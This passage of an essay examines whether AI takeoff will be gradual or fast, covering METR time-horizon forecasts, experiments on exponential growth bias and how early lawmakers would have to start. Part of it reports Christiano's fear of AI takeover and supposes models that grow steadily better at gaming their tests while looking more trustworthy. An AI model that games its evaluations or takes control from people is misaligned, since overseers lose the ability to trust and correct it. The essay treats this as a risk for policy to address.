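Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complicated model, in which basic ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on June 6, 2026. The model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 onward gives between 10 and 16 hours for November 2026, depending on the set of tasks. The reported figure is at least two and a half times that, so AI rose above the exponential in the months when the model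 predicted it would fall below.

The forecast failed as much because of weak data as because of the S-curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the METR data everyone was using in 2025 included only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most. Each task was therefore 7 percent of the evidence in that range. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves. When growth hasn't yet slowed, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues were right that continued growth may depend on further breakthroughs, but their dates were wrong because the data couldn't show when the breakthroughs would run out.

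### What a bias would prove

In philosophy, a debunking argument attacks a belief through its origin. Guy Kahane describes the usual form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011): the process that explains why a person holds the belief doesn't track the truth, so the belief is unjustified. An unjustified belief can still be true.

Suppose you give a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance without knowing what other people think, and then learn that nearly everyone expects gradual change. If they would expect it whether or not a fast takeoff was coming, their opinion is no evidence either way, and you should stay at 30 percent. Discovering the bias removes a reason to go below 30 percent without giving you a reason to go above it.

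The bias argument also fails against anyone who has independent reasons to expect gradual change. Hanson's view rests on how innovation works, Christiano's on incentives, and Moll and Imas's on economics. Some gradualists may have invented reasons for what they already believed, as people do, but we would still need to study bottlenecks to find out whether they will slow AI.

The charge of bias is more plausible for people without such reasons. Researchers could test it by measuring people's exponential growth bias with questions like Levy and Tasoff's, and checking whether those with the strongest bias expect the slowest AI progress. They could also teach half of the participants to calculate compound growth correctly and see whether they then forecast faster AI progress. The claim that people expect gradual change because of a cognitive error is wrong about the best-known gradualists, but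 until someone runs these tests, it is a reasonable guess about much of the public and some commentators.

### Biases in the other direction

If a possible bias were enough to discredit a view, it would also discredit the expectation of a fast takeoff, which may rest on a detailed story. Detail makes an event seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as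 high.

Scenarios of AI takeoff contain many such details. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, written in January 2026, criticizes people who expect human-level AI soon for often relying on narratives and improvised models instead of evidence. This overgeneralizes about the field, since METR's measurements are evidence, but it is a fair warning about how persuasive a month-by-month story can be.

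People who take exponential growth seriously can also extrapolate it too far. The Wright brothers' first airplane had an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour, and in 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 set a record of 2,193. Top speed had doubled about every 12 years. Another 50 years at that rate would give more than 40,000 miles an hour, but no jet has beaten the 1976 record. Growth slowed much sooner in Schrittwieser's own example, a virus. If 100 people are infected and cases double every three days, there will be about 100,000 cases in a month and more cases than people on Earth within three months. People who extrapolated COVID-19 in February 2020 were right that it would spread widely, but its growth still slowed within weeks once people stayed at home.

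### Different starting points

Better arguments haven't brought the two sides together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 percent. The organizers rewarded people for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. According to Asterisk, the superforecasters then lowered their forecast to 2.5 percent, while the experts stayed at 25 percent.

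The institute then had 22 people spend 20 to 80 hours over two months studying one another's arguments, until each side agreed that the other had summarized its arguments accurately. Their forecasts still didn't converge. A skeptic who has debated explosive growth for years concludes in the Asterisk article that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people's starting beliefs determine what they conclude.

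By Bayes' rule, an argument that justifies raising someone's probability of explosive growth from 2.5 to 25 percent must rest on evidence that is 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. An economic model that gives either result depending on its assumptions provides much weaker evidence than that.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) treats a low starting probability for dramatic change as ordinary caution, because crazy things rarely happen and people who predict the largest and fastest transformation in history need extraordinary evidence. He leans toward skepticism but finds none of the skeptical arguments decisive, and he thinks the best of them cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also notes that people who expected rapid progress have the better record of forecasting AI capabilities.

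How low the starting point should be depends on which history one looks at. Economic growth in rich countries stayed close to 2 or 3 percent a year over the last century, so 15 percent a year looks absurd. Another speedup looks less strange given the last ten thousand years, when growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. Choosing between these histories takes judgment, and exponential growth bias explains little of the disagreement, since both sides can calculate compound growth.

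### Which takeoffs the error would hide

Even if all gradualists were biased, the bias would matter only if takeoff had a shape that it causes people to miss, such as a long exponential or growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's doubling time has recently shortened, which makes these cases more relevant than they were in 2018.

Failing to foresee a jump is a different error from underestimating exponential growth. Wilbur Wright and Fermi misjudged how close they were to a threshold, and practice with compound interest would not have helped them. Yudkowsky's examples and the experiments on exponential growth therefore concern different errors, and neither can be used as evidence for the other.

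The shape of takeoff also depends on the scale used to measure AI capability. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis compares measures of AI to temperature. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1, because zero on that scale is arbitrary. Calling growth exponential requires a scale with a true zero, and saying that it is speeding up requires at least units of equal size. Benchmark scores and task lengths have a true zero and equal units as numbers, but it isn't clear that they do as measures of ability.

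The bias therefore supports a weaker claim than its supporters need. If the important measure is how long a task AI can do or how much work it gets done, people will probably notice fast exponential growth late, and even later if the growth rate itself rises. But the bias will make little difference to who anticipates a takeoff that begins with a new idea or a crossed threshold.

### Gradual and dangerous

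Most of the gradualists' arguments count against jumps or quick effects on the economy, but they don't show that a takeoff would be slow or safe. Hanson, for example, doubts that any one AI project will suddenly outrun the world, but he expects growth in the world as a whole to speed up dramatically. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. After another speedup of that size, the economy would double within weeks or months.

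Christiano has become one of the most worried people in the field while still expecting continuous change. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). By takeover he means AI taking control from people, which is different from takeoff. He worries that training rewards AI for scoring well instead of for helping, and that AI is learning to game the scoring.

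That danger doesn't require a sudden jump. An AI that got slightly better at gaming its tests each month would look more trustworthy each month, and people watching for a sudden break would see only steady improvement. Slightly worse versions would come first, as Christiano argued in 2018, and some would be clumsy enough to get caught. Whether catching one helps depends on how developers respond.

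## Planning for growth that people misjudge

Governments and developers need time to respond to dangerous AI, and AI keeps improving while they prepare. Suppose a law takes 18 months to draft, pass and bring into force. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold before the law takes effect. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate that press reports gave in November 2026, it grows 32-fold. At that faster rate, a law drafted for AI that completes five-hour tasks would take effect when AI completes 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work.

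The table compares this growth with what lawmakers would expect if they extended a straight line, repeatedly adding the gain from the latest doubling.

| How the time horizon grows | Straight-line expectation for 18 months | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 2.3-fold | 6-fold |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 3.5-fold | 32-fold |
| Latest doubling took 3.6 months, each later one takes 89 percent as long | 3.5-fold | about 300-fold |

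Lawmakers who compound growth correctly get the first two rows right. In the third row, growth speeds up as it would if r were 1.2, but they would still expect 32-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of nine.

### When to start

Suppose lawmakers want a rule in force by the time AI reaches some level D. If the rule takes L months to prepare and AI's level doubles every T months, they have to start when AI is at D × 2^(−L/T). With D at 160 hours and L at 18 months, they have to start at 27 hours if the level doubles every seven months, and at five hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

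The length of tasks AI could complete passed five hours in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks of about 40 hours, two doublings short of 160. At the faster rate, two doublings take about seven months, so a government that began an 18-month process at that point would finish about 11 months after AI reached 160 hours. The 160-hour level is arbitrary, but the same calculation applies to any level.

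At the faster rate, lawmakers have to start when AI has reached only 3 percent of the level that worries them, which is how full Bartlett's bottle was at 11:55.

Waiting for clearer evidence is therefore risky. If AI's time horizon grew linearly, it would increase as much during a six-month wait as in any other six months. But if it doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples during the wait, increasing by more than it had in its entire history until then.

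Waiting for evidence is worth the delay only if the evidence could change the decision. If preparing costs $1 billion and being unprepared would cost $20 billion, preparing is worthwhile when the danger has more than a 5 percent chance of arriving. An official who already thinks the chance is 20 percent gains nothing by waiting until it looks like 80 percent. If preparing cost $10 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and it could make sense for the same official to wait for evidence.

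This reasoning also applies to a jump, but the formula for when to start doesn't. In the earlier example of a step in year five, the series went from 5 to 106 in a single year. A government that planned to start work when the series reached 50, or even 10, would have started too late. No observed level gives warning of a true jump, so any decision to prepare for one has to rest on a judgment of how likely it is.

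### Correcting the error in the pandemic

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether people choose differently once they understand how fast something is growing. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three online experiments they ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

In one study, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

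In another experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that many people forget how growth speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more strongly. But the message also contained alarming news, which could have increased support without correcting how people judged growth.

The remaining experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half of the participants guessed the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while the others first guessed it for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Guessing in steps probably helped because each step needed only one doubling, which people can do in their heads.

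Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with German political science students in November 2020. The students made about the same error, although the researchers had expected a smaller one because the students had recently learned about exponential functions at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. Students who worked in steps, with a hint to double the number every three days, gave estimates 142 percent higher than the rest.

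These students also rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Their approval of closing restaurants, requiring masks and teaching partly online did not rise significantly. With only 124 students in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. Four independent comparisons also have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The result for contact restrictions is more believable than that chance alone would suggest, because it matches the American one.

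Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalyzed the American data and suspect that 10 to 15 percent of participants misread the questions or clicked at random, which would have pushed the estimates up. Both teams also measured only what people said right after the exercise, not whether they later met fewer friends.

Participants who learned to compound correctly would still have made a poor forecast. The German students read that cases in the United States had doubled in three days, reaching 50,000 on March 25, 2020. Five more doublings at that rate would have given 1.6 million by April 9, but growth slowed and the country had fewer than half a million confirmed cases that day. Teaching people to compound corrects one error, but they still have to judge how long the growth will last.

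### Doubling times and time gained

Rewording a question can reduce the error without any teaching. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease. Without countermeasures, cases grow by 26 percent a day and reach about a million in 30 days. With countermeasures, they grow by 9 percent a day and reach about 13,000.

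Some students read these daily growth rates, while others read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated how many cases the measures would prevent within 30 days, and others estimated how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases.

| Wording | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, cases avoided | 8,600 | 986,000 | 94% |
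| Doubling times, cases avoided | 82,000 | 984,000 | 87% |
| Growth rates, time gained | 60 days | 50 days | 44% |
| Doubling times, time gained | 50 days | 50 days | 36% |

Using doubling times brought the median answer about ten times closer to the truth, but it was still too low by a factor of 12. Asking about time helped much more. One reason may be that the correct answer to the time question was an ordinary-sized number, while the number of cases avoided was about a thousand times larger than any case count in the question.

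Knowing about the bias did not stop most of the students from answering too low. After giving their own estimates, those who had forecast numbers of cases said how they thought most others had answered. In the growth-rate group, 83 percent thought the others had answered too low, as did 91 percent of the doubling-time group. Yet 90 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second had themselves answered too low when forecasting cases without countermeasures.

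In a later analysis of the same experiment, Schonger and Sele found that students underestimated the benefit of slowing growth even more than they underestimated growth itself. They asked how many cases students thought measures to slow growth would avoid, and compared each answer with the difference between the student's own forecasts with and without the measures. Among students who estimated the benefit first, the estimate was only about 37 percent of this difference if they had read growth rates, and 14 percent if they had read doubling times. Among students who made the two forecasts first, the figures were 69 and 81 percent. It therefore helps to forecast growth both with and without a slowdown before estimating what the slowdown would achieve.

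The equivalent for AI would be a policy that makes its time horizon double every seven months instead of every 3.6. One could say that the time horizon would grow sixfold in 18 months instead of 32-fold, or that 32-fold growth would take 35 months instead of 18, a gain of 17 months. The Swiss results suggest that more people would understand the second version. It is also more useful to an official who has to decide whether a law will be ready in time.

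Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, a version of Bartlett's shortcut for doubling times that uses 72 instead of 70. The rule works for interest rates but is inaccurate for growth as fast as AI's. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 228 percent a year, but the rule would give a doubling time of less than four months. The exact formula is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where g is the factor by which the quantity multiplies each year.

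### Charts that readers misread

Exponential growth is easy to extrapolate on a logarithmic chart, but many people can't read one. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84 percent answered correctly with the linear chart and 41 percent with the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, which participants couldn't have read about in the news, the figures were 92 and 10 percent.

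People shown the logarithmic chart also made worse predictions of deaths one week later, tending to guess too high. Exponential growth bias causes the opposite error, but growth was already slowing by then, so anyone who extended the earlier line would have overshot.

Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed which policies people supported. After statistical adjustments, people who saw the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less in favor of closing them in the first place. This evidence is weak because the two groups hardly differed on either question before the adjustments. The adjustments accounted for how well people had understood the chart, which depended on the chart they saw, and adjusting for something the experiment has changed can create false differences.

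*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 2,500 Canadians, support for staying at home was the same whether people saw a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic chart or none. More than half already gave the policy the highest possible rating, so a chart had little room to increase their support.

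A short lesson may help people read charts. In the Vilnius experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, students saw two slides explaining their chart and then answered the same questions again. Among those with a linear chart, the share who correctly predicted which outbreak a third country would follow rose from 61 to 93 percent. Among those with a logarithmic chart, computer science students improved from 35 to 89 percent at reading a value between two labels, but language students improved only from 50 to 58 percent. No comparison group skipped the lesson, and the second set of charts had extra gridlines and labels, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer charts or a second attempt.

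None of these experiments involved AI, and their effects on policy support may not carry over to it. Everyone understands that more infections are bad, so people who see that cases will rise 32-fold have an obvious reason to want action. But if they see that AI's time horizon will rise 32-fold, they may welcome it or doubt that it matters outside METR's tests. Although Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament included questions about AI, neither tested whether a different presentation would improve the forecasts. Researchers could test the effect on AI policy directly by showing officials the same METR data as either growth rates or doubling times, and asking when they would start work on a rule.

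### Forecasts and thresholds

A forecast of AI progress is more useful to planners if it gives a range of doubling times instead of one future level. For example, if AI's time horizon doubles every three to seven months, it will grow between 3.3-fold and 16-fold in a year, and will go from 40 hours to 160 in six to 14 months. Planners can then check whether six months is enough time to prepare. Forecasters should also state the latest doubling time next to the long-run one, because a single average would not show any acceleration.

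Lawmakers can avoid relying on a forecast by agreeing in advance on what they will do if AI reaches a capability threshold. Skeptics can accept such a rule because it imposes little burden if AI never reaches the threshold. But the threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, to allow for growth between tests and during the response. If evaluators test AI every three months and developers need two more months to act, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months could grow 2.6-fold in those five months. The threshold should then be less than 40 percent of the dangerous level, and lower still if growth might speed up.

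A threshold can also become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes mandatory testing for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power needed to train an equally good AI falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, 18 months after a model had just exceeded the threshold, a developer could train an equally good one with about a fifth of the computing power and escape testing. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem but needs a reliable test, and METR's tasks had become too easy for the best AIs by May 2026.

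### Shortening the response

Planners can also reduce the time they need. If a ready draft and trained inspectors let lawmakers bring a law into force in six months instead of 18, AI would grow about threefold before then instead of 32-fold. That would help more than any plausible improvement in forecasting, even if forecasters missed a jump.

Delays often come from routine procedures that someone could change beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from late 2020, when US regulators met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its developers announced the final trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

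The same paper describes a scenario in which the technological and political changes of the past century happen in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The paper recommends starting slow work now, such as removing obstacles to the use of AI in government and designing institutions for new areas of law. It says that future AI could solve some problems for us, but that others will arrive before that AI does.

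Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could also save time by reporting progress on unreleased models months before the public sees it. But they could not warn of a jump that surprised the companies' own staff.

### Anthropic's delay

A developer can also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following them voluntarily.

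Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI act in line with human values and intentions). No particular incident led to the decision, so the company acted before there was clear evidence of harm. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*).

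A single six-week delay postpones growth by six weeks but doesn't slow it afterward. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 30 percent in six weeks. A wait that applies to every new model slows growth itself, and has a larger effect as growth speeds up. In the earlier example with an r of 2, the first doubling takes 12 months and the tenth about 16 days. If each doubling required one new model and a 14-day wait, the first would take 4 percent longer and the tenth almost twice as long. Doublings could then never come less than 14 days apart, however capable the AI became.

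Both measures bind only Anthropic, which can drop them at any time. Amodei had already called for slower progress in a September essay, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei partly answered this objection by proposing a law that would apply to every company. The law would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

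Long pauses can create a hardware overhang, but a six-week pause is too short for this to matter much. If the computing power used for training doubles every year, the jump after six weeks would be about 8 percent.

### The case against acting early

Amodei explains that Anthropic did not ask for strict rules sooner because a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. At the time, the company expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests and report incidents, and in 2026 it began to ask for binding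 rules.

The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly a draft can become outdated. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add these rules during the negotiations.

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases, and it could let less careful developers catch up. It is hard to judge how much Anthropic loses by its own delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors apparently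 didn't expect a large loss, though a share price doesn't measure what patients or customers lose by waiting.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, object to policies that work only if one forecast is right. They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever happens. Their examples include reporting AI incidents, hiring technical experts in government and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society less resilient, because many people would depend on those companies' safeguards and fewer people could study the risks or build defenses.

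Resilience has limits too. Defenses that take years to build won't keep up with AI that improves 32-fold in 18 months unless someone starts early. Resilience also works best against harms people can recover from. People might not get a second chance if AI took control from them, as Christiano fears, so the argument for slowing down beforehand is much stronger for that risk.

### Steps for every kind of takeoff

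Planners don't have to settle which takeoff to expect before they choose what to do, because some steps are useful in all cases.

| Step | Gradual takeoff | Fast but continuous takeoff | Discontinuous takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast doubling times | Gives years of warning | Gives months of warning | Gives no warning |
| Agree on thresholds | Leaves time to respond | Works with a large margin | Takes effect after the jump |
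| Draft rules and train staff early | May need revision | Saves the most important months | Allows a quick response |
| Prepare to pause | Rarely needed | Gains time | Can stop further growth |
| Strengthen defenses | Useful against ordinary threats too | Useful if started early | In place before the jump |

The last three steps are useful in every column because they don't depend on seeing the change coming. Strengthening defenses is the easiest to justify, since a hospital that fixes its software or a city that prepares for epidemics benefits even if AI stops improving tomorrow. Drafting rules early takes little work compared with enforcing them, so little is lost if a draft fits the wrong technology and has to be thrown away.

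A developer also gives up much less by preparing to pause than by pausing. Before an emergency, it can decide who has the authority to stop a training run, practice stopping one and agree with regulators on the conditions for restarting it. The developer may never use these plans if takeoff is gradual, but if AI capabilities jump, it can stop training the day it notices, without first spending a few weeks deciding who has the authority.
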